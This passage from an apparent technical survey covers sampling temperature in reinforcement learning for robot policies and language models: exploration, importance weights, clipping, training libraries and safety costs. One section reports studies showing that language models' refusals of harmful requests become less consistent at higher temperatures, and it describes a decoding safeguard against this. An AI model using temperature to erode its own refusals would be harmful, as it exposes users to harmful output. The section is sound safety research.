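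Suppose a policy gives one option 98% and another 2%. Its entropy is about 0.1 nats, and raising that to the 0.3 nats that Liu and colleagues recommend takes a temperature of nearly 1.7. A policy with a 90% to 10% split already has an entropy of 0.33 nats at T = 1, so it would need a temperature slightly below one.

Robot policies such as OpenVLA, which train for many passes over their demonstrations, may well be closer to the first case. But the entropy target of 0.3 comes from a language model solving mathematics and programming problems. For a robot, some of the entropy would be jitter between neighbouring bins, so the right target might be higher.

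The benefit of a higher temperature also depends on how often the policy already earns a reward. By the formula for mixed groups, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time gets both successes and failures in 98% of its groups of eight. A higher temperature then helps mainly on problems the policy always fails, and it lowers the reward on the rest. But in the 256-bin example, the useful bin has a probability of only 0.1% at T = 1, so under 1% of groups contain a success, compared with 6.5% at T = 1.6.

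Tasks also differ in how much randomness they tolerate. A robot that moves its hand a little too far can often correct itself, and several routes may lead to the same reward, whereas one wrong digit in a calculation can make the whole answer wrong. The robot experiments also ran in simulation, where dropping a can does no damage.

These explanations fit the results, but the three studies differ in model, task, reward and training recipe. None varied only the starting entropy, so its contribution to the difference in results is unknown. Some methods adjust the temperature during training instead of fixing it in advance.

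### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more likely to give solutions it could already produce. The answer affects how much a higher temperature can help.

The second view is trivially right about support in the strict sense, because the softmax gives every allowed token a nonzero probability and training can only change those probabilities. The dispute is about practical support, meaning what the model produces within a realistic number of attempts. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

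*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sides of that debate. Yue and colleagues found that trained models do better with few attempts per problem, but that the original models overtake them with many. In an invented example, an original model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, and a trained one solves 60 of them 90% of the time and the rest never. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 2% on average and the trained model 54%. With 256 attempts, the original solves 99% and the trained model only 60%. Training has made the model more useful in ordinary use, but it can no longer solve 40 problems that it could once solve given enough attempts.

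Others blame short training runs for results like this. Yao and colleagues cite work in which prolonged training led models to new kinds of solutions. They also cite experiments by Wu's team in which training occasionally produced correct answers that the original model could not produce.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* gives this side some support. Liu and colleagues found that their trained model beat the starting model at every k from 8 to 128. On each version of LiveCodeBench, it solved more than ten problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. On AIME 2025, the lead shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. They attribute the narrowing to AIME's answers being whole numbers below a thousand, which a model may guess by luck in many attempts.

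However, the starting model can fail a problem 128 times even when a solution is within its support. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails 128 times in a row about 8% of the time, and across hundreds of problems this will happen to some. Thousands of attempts would give a firmer answer, but any cutoff would still be arbitrary, whether 1% or 0.01%.

Yao and colleagues argue that both sides are right about different stages of training. They calculate how one update changes the logit of a token v, on average, when the answer is a single token. If π(v) is the token's probability, A(v) its advantage and η the learning rate, the expected change is:

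η × π(v) × [ (1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ_{u≠v} π(u) × A(u) ]

The bracket equals the token's advantage minus the average advantage over all tokens. The change therefore depends on how much better than average the token is, multiplied by how often the policy samples it. If the policy almost never samples a token, the change is tiny, however good the token is.

For example, suppose a model has three tokens to choose from. A usable token succeeds half the time and has a probability of 59%, a poor one never succeeds and has 40%, and the best one always succeeds but has only 1%. The usable token's logit rises about 17 times as fast as the best token's. The best token's probability falls at first because the usable token takes a growing share. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage, and it corresponds to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

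Later, the usable token might reach a probability of 98%, with the other two at 1% each. Its reward is then no better than average, so its logit stops rising, while the best token's logit still rises whenever the policy samples it. In this exploration stage, prolonged training can make once-rare solutions more likely. This stage can begin only if the policy still samples the best token occasionally, and a real training run may end before that happens.

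A higher temperature can change the first stage. At T = 1.6, the policy samples the best token 4.2% of the time instead of 1%. If the update also uses the tempered probabilities, the best token's logit rises about two and a half times as fast as at T = 1, and its probability grows from the start instead of falling. If the update uses the original probabilities, it needs importance weights because the samples came from the tempered distribution.

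The calculation treats each logit as a separate number that training can adjust freely. In a real network, an update for one problem changes the model's behaviour on others, which may make a rare solution more or less likely.

The number of rollouts also limits which behaviours training can find. If SimpleVLA-RL draws eight rollouts for each of 64 task instances per step, 300 steps give about 150,000 rollouts, not counting groups that dynamic sampling discards. A behaviour that appears once in ten million rollouts at a given temperature will probably never appear in training. A higher temperature could make it common enough to be sampled, or make it rarer still if it depends on many ordinary tokens being sampled correctly. The policy with no demonstrations shows that some behaviours remain very unlikely to be sampled at T = 1.6.

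Pushing the can doesn't settle the dispute, because a behaviour missing from the task demonstrations can still be in the policy's practical support. A direct test would be to sample the policy many thousands of times at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.6 before reinforcement learning, and count the pushes. If the policy already pushed the can once in a few hundred attempts at 1.0, training only made an existing behaviour more common. If pushes appeared only at 1.6, that would be evidence that the higher temperature led to the discovery.

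## Learning from samples drawn at a different temperature

SimpleVLA-RL sampled its rollouts at T = 1.6 but always picked the most likely token in evaluation, so the same network acted as two different policies. Its unmodified probabilities, at T = 1, define a third. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the policy that the update improves, and off-policy otherwise. Anyone who samples at a temperature above one has to choose which of these policies to improve.

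### Training the tempered policy

The simplest choice is to improve the policy that drew the rollouts. After the rollouts have earned their rewards, the trainer divides the logits by the sampler's T before computing any log probability. If the sampler drew token a with advantage A, the update changes the logit of every token v in proportion to:

A × (1[v = a] − q(v)) / T

Here q is the tempered distribution, and 1[v = a] is one for the sampled token and zero for the rest. Averaged over many draws, these changes raise the expected reward at temperature T. GRPO also compares each token's probability before and after an update. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) compute both at the sampling temperature in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*.

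This approach needs no correction and gives every rollout full weight, but the reward includes the effects of mistakes caused by the noise. Suppose a careful grasp works 95% of the time at T = 1 but 40% at T = 1.6, while a rough push works 80% of the time at both. Training at T = 1.6 favours the push, even though the grasp works better at T = 1.

### Keeping T = 1 as the target

The alternative is to improve the policy at T = 1 and correct for the fact that another policy drew the samples. For any quantity f that depends on the sampled token:

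average of f under p = average of (p(a) / q(a)) × f(a) under q

The ratio p(a) / q(a) is the importance weight. The sampler records q(a), the trainer computes p(a) at T = 1, and the update multiplies the sample's contribution by this weight. By the power formula, the weight equals Z × p(a)^(1 − 1/T), where Z is the sum that rescales the tempered probabilities. For the policy with 256 bins at T = 1.6, Z is 1.59.

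| Bin | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1.6 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 90% | 59% | 1.53 |
| Runner-up | 9% | 14% | 0.64 |
| Rare useful bin | 0.1% | 0.84% | 0.12 |
| Each useless bin | 0.0036% | 0.10% | 0.034 |

The sampler draws the useful bin 8.4 times as often, but each draw counts only 0.12 times as much, so the average update to its logit is the same as without the higher temperature. The higher temperature makes learning more reliable, because a run of 100 draws will probably miss the bin at T = 1 but has a better than even chance of including it at T = 1.6.

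The cost is that a few heavily weighted samples come to dominate the update. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight. In *Let It Calm*, Yang and colleagues derive the mean squared weight for one token:

Σ p(a)^(1/T) × Σ p(a)^(2 − 1/T)

The mean squared weight is smallest at T = 1, where it equals one, and grows as T moves away in either direction. In the 256-bin example it is 1.59 × 0.90 = 1.43 at T = 1.6, so 100 draws give an effective sample size of about 70. If the tokens are independent, the mean squared weight of a sequence is the product of its tokens' mean squared weights. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the actual number of draws. It also includes a policy whose bins follow a bell curve, for which the mean squared weight is T / √(2T − 1).

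| Policy and temperature | 1 token | 7 tokens | 56 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tail, T = 1.2 | 96% | 74% | 9% |
| Flat tail, T = 1.6 | 70% | 8% | 1 in 600 million |
| Bell curve, T = 1.6 | 93% | 59% | 1.4% |

One robot command is seven tokens, and one SimpleVLA-RL chunk is 56. With the flat tail at T = 1.6, only 2.4% of commands consist entirely of favourite tokens, but each has a weight of about 20, so together they carry 48% of the total weight. The most ordinary commands in the batch therefore determine almost all of the update. The weights are much less uneven with the bell curve, but even then a full correction over one chunk discards nearly all the data.

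### Weighting each token separately

Trainers therefore rarely use the full weight of a sequence. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard compromise of multiplying each token's contribution by only that token's ratio and ignoring the ratios of the others. In the flat-tail example, the effective sample size then stays at 70% for every token, regardless of the sequence's length.

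Much of the research on these ratios concerns the slightly different probabilities that rollout software and training software can compute from the same network. The same algebra applies to a difference in temperature, though the gap between the probabilities is usually much wider.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a per-token ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the tokens before it. In the flat-tail example at T = 1.6, 84% of commands already contain a useless bin by the time the policy chooses the seventh token, compared with 5% at T = 1. The update would therefore improve the T = 1 policy mostly in situations that this policy seldom reaches. That might help a robot learn to recover from mistakes, but it is a different objective from doing well at T = 1. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) uses per-token ratios for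 another kind of altered sampling, and accordingly calls its objective a surrogate and does not claim an unbiased estimate.

### Capping the weights

Another compromise is truncated importance sampling, which caps the weights. *SciWalker* (2026), a pipeline for training models on scientific programming, caps each token's weight at 2. That cap would not change any single-token weight in the 256-bin example, where the largest is 1.53.

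Capping the weight of a whole seven-token command at 2 raises the effective sample size from 8% to about 18%, but it also adds bias. At T = 1, 91% of the policy's commands use the favourite bin for at least five tokens and the runner-up for any others. After capping, these commands carry only 68% of the total weight. Unusual commands make up the difference, so the update partly optimises for the noisy policy. *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that, in general, both capping and masking, which drops samples with extreme weights, lower the variance but bring back some of the bias that the weights should remove.

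*Let It Calm* suggests that the correction is not always worthwhile. Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature during each answer, with and without capped weights as a correction. The uncorrected version beat fixed temperatures on both a Llama and a Qwen model, measured by the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct. They report the same result for the corrected version only on Llama. However, they found the correction essential for steady gains on a stricter measure based on the worst of the 16 answers.

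### Why clipping slows a rare token

GRPO also limits a second ratio. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for training with low-precision arithmetic, splits the exact weight into two factors. With temperature as the source of the mismatch, they are:

p_new(a) / q_old(a) = (p_new(a) / p_old(a)) × (p_old(a) / q_old(a))

The first factor measures how much training has changed the policy since it generated the rollouts, and the second corrects for temperature. GRPO clips the first factor, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, which produces the 20% limit on increases mentioned earlier.

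Because the limit is proportional, it restricts rare tokens the most in absolute terms. A token at 50% can rise to 60% on one batch of rollouts, while a newly found token at 0.1% can only reach 0.12%, however high its reward. SimpleVLA-RL's wider clip range loosens this limit. When the trainer makes a single update per batch, the clip has no effect because the ratio is exactly one when the trainer computes the gradient, and the learning rate then determines how fast the probabilities change.

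Training the tempered policy also loosens the limit. The useful bin starts at 0.84% at T = 1.6, so it needs about 22 increases of 20% to reach one half, compared with 34 from 0.1%. For a rare token, a 20% increase in probability at T = 1.6 also corresponds to an increase of about 34% at T = 1, because the odds at T = 1 are the tempered odds raised to the power 1.6.

The two factors should stay separate. If a trainer clips their product, the product for the favourite in the 256-bin example starts at 1.53, above the upper limit, so a success with that bin has no effect while a failure still lowers its probability. For a useless bin, the product starts at 0.034, below the lower limit, so a failure has no effect. The policy would lose confidence in its best action without learning to avoid the bad ones. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*,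 similarly note that exact ratios remove the bias caused by temperature but that clipping brings part of it back.

### Leaving the mismatch uncorrected

A trainer can also sample at a high temperature T, compute log probabilities at temperature 1, and apply no importance weights. The update then does not follow the gradient of expected reward at either temperature.

Suppose every sample has the same advantage c, so the rewards don't distinguish better tokens from worse ones. On-policy, the updates to each logit cancel on average, but sampling from the higher-temperature distribution q leaves a change in token v's logit proportional to c × (q(v) − p(v)), where p is the policy. In the 256-bin example at T = 1.6, a positive c lowers the favourite's logit by 0.31 units and raises the useless bins' logits by 0.25 in total, which flattens the policy, while a negative c sharpens it.

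GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group of rollouts, but their average over tokens can still be negative, because many trainers weight every token equally and long rollouts therefore count for more. Suppose four correct answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500 each. The advantages are +1 and −1, but the average over all tokens is −0.5. Wrong answers are often longer, and when they are, sampling at a high temperature without correcting for it tends to sharpen the policy, which works against the exploration the high temperature was meant to provide.

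Wang and colleagues tested this on a language model with two billion parameters, sampling at T = 1.2 and training at T = 1. They compared two ways of handling answers that hit the length limit. When they counted these answers as failures, the average advantage was negative and entropy fell by about 0.012 nats per training step. When they excluded them from the update, the average advantage was positive and entropy rose by about 0.021 nats per step. Entropy started at 0.3 nats, so either drift would matter within a few dozen steps if it continued. With sampling and training both at T = 1, entropy barely changed under either rule. Dividing the trainer's logits by the sampling temperature removed 98% of the difference between the rules, but Wang and colleagues tested this correction at T = 0.7, not at T = 1.2.

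Cutting off the tail before sampling, as people often do at high temperatures, adds a mismatch that dividing the logits by T does not fix. The trainer also has to rescale its probabilities over the tokens the sampler kept. Importance weights are a poor substitute because they can't account for tokens the sampler never draws. In tests at T = 1 with the tail cut off, exact per-token weights left 98% of the drift. On a nine-billion-parameter model, ten further training steps lowered accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 78.7% to 75.3% without correction, but raised it to 84.2% with rescaling.

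### What training libraries do

Most current libraries train the tempered policy. Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers, without running it, and found that 13 divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature. These include verl, OpenRLHF, both GRPO trainers in Hugging Face's TRL, and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL. PyTorch's torchtitan began doing so only in October 2026.

Megatron-LM RL, ROLL, torchforge, OpenPipe ART and Atropos do not correct the update for the sampling temperature. It could not be determined whether the last library, tinker-cookbook, does. The omission makes no difference at T = 1, the most common default. An operator who raised the temperature to 1.6 in one of these five libraries would get the uncorrected update unless they changed the code.

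torchgfn's *Exploration Strategies*, the documentation of a library for generative models called GFlowNets, takes the other view and treats T = 1 as on-policy. It warns that any other temperature makes training off-policy, and for continuous tasks it suggests starting high and lowering the temperature to one during training, which removes the mismatch by the end.

### Training hot and deploying cold

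Even a correctly trained tempered policy changes when an operator lowers the temperature. Going from T = 1.6 to T = 1 raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1.6, so a split of 90% to 10% becomes 97% to 3%. This should usually help, because the policy learned to succeed despite noise that it no longer faces.

Lowering the temperature after training can also discard something the policy has learned. If training at T = 1.6 has raised a better action's probability to 40%, against 60% for the old action, the better action falls to 34% at T = 1, and a policy that always picks its most likely token never uses it. Randomness can also be part of why a policy works. OpenVLA acts on one camera image with no memory, so if it always picks the most likely token, a robot that jams against an obstacle and keeps seeing the same image will repeat the same command indefinitely. At T = 1.6, it might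 sample a different command that frees the robot.

Importance weights can't solve this when the deployed policy always takes the most likely token, because a rollout containing any other token would get a weight of zero. In the 256-bin example, 2.4% of commands sampled at T = 1.6 would keep a nonzero weight, and almost no 56-token chunks would.

Dang and colleagues come closest to measuring this effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model at several temperatures and tested every version at T = 1. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

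| Training temperature | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |

Training at 1.5 did no visible harm at T = 1, but its advantage is too small to rely on. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer on it accounts for two thirds of the one-point lead over 1.2 in the first column. The comparison also mixes how much the model learned at each temperature with how well that learning carried over to T = 1. Testing each model at its own training temperature as well would separate the two. For robots, the change from sampling at 1.6 to always choosing the most likely token is larger. SimpleVLA-RL's high success rates show that a policy can still perform well after this change, but not whether the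 same policy would have scored higher or lower with some randomness left in.

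## Safety and reliability costs of acting outside the data

A cloned policy avoids a dangerous action only by giving it a low probability. The operator never drove the gripper into the table, so training lowered the probability of that movement and of every harmless movement missing from the recordings. Sampling at a temperature above one makes hitting the table more likely.

### A one-in-a-million action

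Suppose one of the 253 useless bins in the 256-bin example is dangerous, and the policy gives it a probability of one in a million. At T = 1.6, the power formula turns 10⁻⁶ into 10^(−3.75), or 0.000178. Dividing by the denominator of 1.59 gives about 0.000112, or 112 times the original probability.

If an event has probability q per decision, the chance that it occurs at least once in n independent decisions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, as with tail draws. The table gives this chance for 10,000 decisions. The last column assumes one decision per command and five commands a second, the rate that *SCALE* (2026), a paper on decoding for robot policies, reports for OpenVLA's training data.

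| Temperature | Probability per decision | At least once in 10,000 decisions | Average time between occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 56 hours |
| 1.2 | 1 in 110,000 | 9% | 6 hours |
| 1.6 | 1 in 8,900 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 1 in 2,800 | 97% | 9 minutes |

To bring the risk at T = 1.6 back to one in a million, training would have to lower the action's probability at T = 1 to about one in 1.9 billion. Behaviour cloning is unlikely to do this reliably, since it barely lowers the probability of actions that are already this rare.

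A bell-shaped distribution helps less than one might expect. With a standard deviation of four bins, a bin with a probability of one in a million still rises to about 5.9 in 100,000, which gives a 45% chance of sampling it at least once in 10,000 decisions. The shape affects the bin's new probability only through the denominator, which is 3.0 instead of 1.59. A bell curve does have far fewer bins about this rare, since the bins further out are much less likely still.

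The real risk is spread less evenly across the 10,000 decisions than in the calculation. A sharp downward movement is harmless in mid-air but dangerous just above the table, so only some of the decisions matter. Each command also lasts only a fifth of a second at this rate, and the next may correct it. The starting figure of one in a million is hard to trust because no ordinary set of demonstrations is large enough to check it, so the true risk could be well above or below the tabulated figures.

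### From unusable output to damage

The mildest failure is an output that no program can use. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measured this with the language model Phi-4, which had to write tree-structured expressions as text that could be converted back into the originals. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the share of outputs that passed an automatic check fell from 89.6% to 70.5%, and the share of expressions recovered from the text fell from 35.7% to 13.9%.

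Accuracy on expressions with two levels of nesting stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature, while accuracy on those with five levels fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. This fits the earlier calculation of how tail draws add up, since a deeper expression usually needs more correct tokens in a row. Validity fell by about a fifth and accuracy by about three fifths, so many of the extra errors were probably well-formed expressions with the wrong content, which a format check can't catch.

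Masking every token that isn't an action, as *SCALE* did in its tests of sampling, prevents a robot policy from producing malformed commands. Every sampled command is then a valid movement, but a valid movement can still drive the hand into the table. Without the mask, a stray word might make the controller reject the command and hold still, which could be safer.

A valid command can still make the robot fail its task. In the simplest case, this wastes one attempt, but a bent gripper spoils later attempts too, and harm to objects or people may be permanent. *SLAC* (2025), which presents a method for reinforcement learning on real robots, warns that exploration with no notion of safety can irreversibly damage hardware.

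The robot may also reach a state that its operator never took it to, even if it hasn't failed yet. Compounding error starts this way. The policy and any value estimate learned from the same recordings are unreliable there, so a safeguard that relies on either one may act on an output that is confident but wrong.

### Robot policies at different sampling temperatures

*SCALE* gives the most detailed recent measurements of how sampling affects robot policies while they act. It tested two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, on the four task sets of the simulated LIBERO benchmark. Each set has ten tasks with 50 attempts per task, and the table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds.

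| Policy and decoding | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, most likely token | 86.2% | 86.2% | 77.7% | 52.7% | 75.7% |
| OpenVLA, T = 1 | 85.1% | 87.9% | 78.9% | 54.7% | 76.7% |
| π0-FAST, most likely token | 96.6% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| π0-FAST, T = 1 | 87.0% | 94.6% | 83.5% | 72.2% | 84.3% |

Temperature made almost no difference to OpenVLA. Its average success rate stayed between 76.2% and 76.5% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a spread smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (about 0.7 points). π0-FAST did clearly worse with sampling. Its average failure rate rose from 8.8% to 15.7%, and its failure rate on the Spatial tasks nearly quadrupled.

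*SCALE* attributes the models' different best temperatures to the size of their action vocabularies, 2,048 tokens for π0-FAST and 256 for OpenVLA. That agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a longer tail gained more probability. But an OpenVLA token sets one number in one command, while a π0-FAST token can shape the movement over a chunk of ten commands, so the effect of a bad draw can also last longer in π0-FAST. Separating the two explanations would require testing a policy with a large vocabulary in which each token affects only one command.

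Other tests also found small effects or gains. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) describes a policy that fills in its action tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, it succeeded 96.2% of the time without randomness and 96.4% at a fixed temperature. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 beat always choosing the most likely token. With a trained scorer filtering its candidates, Hong and colleagues' planner improved from 52.6% at T = 0 to 60.0% at T = 1.25, then dropped sharply from T = 1.75 onward.

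The tests of robot policies stop at T = 1, so they provide little evidence about acting at T = 1.6. They also count only successes, so a robot that gently misses a cup gets the same score as one that sweeps it off the table. The success rate can therefore stay the same even when the way the robot fails changes.

### Generated trajectories that break the physics

Randomness in the training data can also harm a policy. In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters to create extra training examples for robots. They fine-tuned the model on recorded trajectories, then had it generate four possible continuations from a recorded starting state and action. A filter scored each continuation and kept the best. They then trained a policy on the real and generated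 data together.

They repeated this at four generation temperatures and tested the resulting policies. Meta-World ML30 is a set of 30 simulated arm tasks scored by success rate, and Cheetah-dir is a simulated running task scored by reward.

| Generation temperature | Meta-World ML30 | Cheetah-dir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 897 |
| 0.2 | 67.3% | 917 |
| 0.4 | 69.8% | 938 |
| 0.8 | 59.6% | 875 |

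Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 helped, but 0.8 did worse than 0 on both benchmarks. On ML30, the gaps between 0.4 and the other two temperatures are several times the spread across the three seeds, but the 3.4-point gap between 0 and 0.8 is less certain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sampling at 0.8 produced transitions off the "manifold" of real data, meaning steps that the robot's physics wouldn't produce, and that the filter couldn't remove them all.

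The filter seems to account for most of the gain at a temperature of 0.4. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, ML30 success fell from 69.8% to 62.1%, close to the 63.0% at a temperature of zero. At zero, the four continuations should be nearly identical, so the filter has little to choose between. Randomness apparently helped by giving the filter better options, and did harm once too few of the four were good.

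The study shows losses at a temperature below one, but that temperature isn't comparable with the T of a policy that samples tokens. The model outputs states and actions as continuous numbers, so it has no action logits to divide, and a temperature of one has no special status. No robot acted on a random draw, and the losses came later, through a policy that had learned from impossible examples.

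### How consistently language models refuse

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, but a refusal is a sequence of sampled tokens. Like the robot's avoidance of the table, it depends on the probabilities the model learned in training.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the answers from the five seeds did not all get the same label.

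| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

On average, the share rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, with half of the increase occurring by T = 0.3. The figures at T = 0 should in principle be zero, since the sampler always takes the most likely token. Larsen attributes them partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which can change which token is ranked most likely. The labelling model, which ran at its default temperature of one, also added some noise. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 inconsistent requests at T = 0 had five identical answers that received different labels.

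Less consistent answers were not more harmful in this test. The models complied least often at T = 1, in 3.0% of answers, though Larsen suspects that some answers were too incoherent to help anyone. Many inconsistencies were mild. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests got more than one label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. For the Llama model, the least stable requests were about copyrighted text, where it is unclear what counts as harmful, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable.

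Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested temperatures above one in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse, and sampled ten answers to each prompt at each temperature. They cut off the tail of unlikely tokens before sampling, which keeps text readable at high temperatures. At T = 2, on average, 91.9% of the refusals that a model gave at T = 0 were still coherent refusals. Across the models and three test sets, this figure ranged from 84% to 98%.

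Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that a model had answered harmlessly at T = 0. At T = 2, 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers to these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. The risk for a single answer is small, but a service that gives a million such answers a day would still produce thousands of harmful ones.

Temperature doesn't affect all prompts equally. If each refusal independently had an 8.1% chance of failing, 57% of the refused prompts would fail at least once in ten samples. Howard and colleagues found coherent answers that weren't refusals for 15% to 38% of these prompts, depending on the model. The measures differ slightly, because only the first counts incoherent text as a failure, but the gap suggests that failures cluster on borderline prompts. Robots' dangerous actions probably cluster too, perhaps in a few awkward positions.

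*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also reports that protection weakened at higher temperatures in reasoning models trained to make a safety decision before they start reasoning.

### Simulators, real robots and live systems

By the earlier estimate, SimpleVLA-RL's training draws about 150,000 rollouts, which makes 15 million decisions at 100 commands per rollout. A dangerous action whose probability at T = 1 stayed at one in a million would occur about 15 times if training sampled at T = 1 and 1,700 times at T = 1.6. In a simulator, the policy can learn from those 1,700 failures and each new rollout starts with an undamaged robot, but on a real arm every one of them would be an accident.

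A developer can run a software agent on a copy of a system and restore the copy after a mistake, but an agent working on the live system may send a payment or delete a record that nobody can recover.

A simulated failure teaches the policy something only if it affects the reward. SimpleVLA-RL rewards only success, so a robot that knocks over a glass but still moves the can to the right place gets the full reward. Training would make the whole sequence of actions more likely, including the one that knocked over the glass.

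Penalizing danger doesn't always solve this. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated drone with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward penalized collisions and coming too close to obstacles or the edge of the arena. PPO still gave up safety for a higher task reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The paper's own method kept violations low throughout training while achieving a similar task reward, and the resulting policy avoided obstacles on a real drone. The paper acknowledges that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair.

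*SLAC* first learns a compact set of movements in a simulator, with penalties for large actions, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force. Reinforcement learning on the real robot then chooses among these movements instead of raw motor commands. Random choices among them should do less damage because the penalties discourage the most violent movements, but this protection depends on the simulator correctly predicting which movements are violent.

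### What a test at one temperature can establish

Passing a safety test at T = 1 doesn't show that the same network is safe at T = 1.6. If a policy makes 10,000 decisions at T = 1 without a dangerous action, its true rate of dangerous actions at that temperature is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. In the 256-bin example, if the rate is exactly 3 in 10,000, sampling at T = 1.6 raises it to about 0.4% when a single bin is dangerous and to about 3% when 200 dangerous bins share the probability equally. The test at T = 1 can't distinguish these two cases.

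A tester can save the policy's logits during a run at T = 1 and use them to calculate how likely each action would have been at T = 1.6, but only in the states that the policy reached during that run. At the higher temperature, the policy will reach other states, and its logits there can't be calculated from the old run, so the tester still has to run the policy at the temperature that operators will use.

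Higher temperatures also require more samples. With the Llama model, Larsen compared the label of one answer with the majority label of all five at the same temperature. The labels agreed for 98.7% of requests at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Using three answers at T = 1 raised agreement only to 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the tested answers are among the five that determine the majority. Larsen recommends increasing the number of samples as the temperature rises.

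*RefusalBench* (2026) compares 18 models on 141 biological research prompts, with five trials per prompt at a single temperature of 0.7. It acknowledges that five trials are too few to describe rare behaviour. If a model does something on 1% of attempts, five trials will miss it about 95% of the time.

### Limits and checks outside the policy

A robot's safety arguably shouldn't depend on its policy giving dangerous actions a low probability. An external limit can block a dangerous command however the policy chose it. *X-Safe* (2026) does this for robot arms by restricting each action to the free space around the arm. With this safeguard, the performance of a policy that generates continuous commands by diffusion fell by 7%, compared with 20% under RAIL, an older safeguard.

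RAIL predicts where the arm could go using a simplified model of it, and intervenes only when the proposed movement would cause a collision. X-Safe restricts movement wherever space is tight, even if the proposed action is safe, which in effect slows the robot near obstacles. The safeguarded policy had no action logits, so these results don't show how much a limit would reduce performance at T = 1.6. The reduction would probably be larger, since the limit would have more bad commands to correct.

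Such limits cover only the dangers that someone has specified. A rule against collisions, for example, won't stop a robot from pouring water over a laptop without touching it.

Another option is to check the sampled actions and refuse to act if none looks safe. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests this with OpenVLA-OFT, which samples several candidate actions. The simplest check is the policy's own confidence, but under temperature sampling this confidence had a correlation of only −0.25 with safety violations. A separately trained predictor reached −0.40, which is still far from reliable.

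*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* then used a threshold on each score to decide when to act, aiming to keep violations to 5% of executed actions. It met this target on 49% of the random splits of the data when the score was the policy's confidence, and on 86% when the score came from the trained predictor. An operator who raises the temperature after setting such a threshold should set it again, because the candidates now come from a different distribution.

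The policy's confidence can still help predict failure. In 6,000 OpenVLA attempts on LIBERO, *SCALE* found that success dropped sharply when the average probability of the most likely token was very low. Low confidence may therefore be a useful reason to stop, although high confidence is a poor guarantee of safety.

For language models, Howard and colleagues make the check at T = 0. Their method first generates a few tokens of each answer without randomness. If these tokens begin a refusal, the model returns that refusal. Otherwise, the method discards them and samples a new answer at the high temperature. At T = 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. The method can't help when the model already answers a harmful request at T = 0.

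A safeguard can also fail if it is exposed to the randomness it is meant to contain. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a simulated running robot with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is in danger. One test added Gaussian noise to every action, including the recovery controller's. The average number of falls rose from 164 without noise to 388 at a noise level of 0.10, though results varied widely between the ten seeds. At 0.20, when the noise was about as large as the recovery movements, the average reached 1,659. Although the test varied added noise rather than sampling temperature, the results suggest that a safeguard should act after the last random draw, with no noise added to its commands.

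### Looking for rare failures in a simulator

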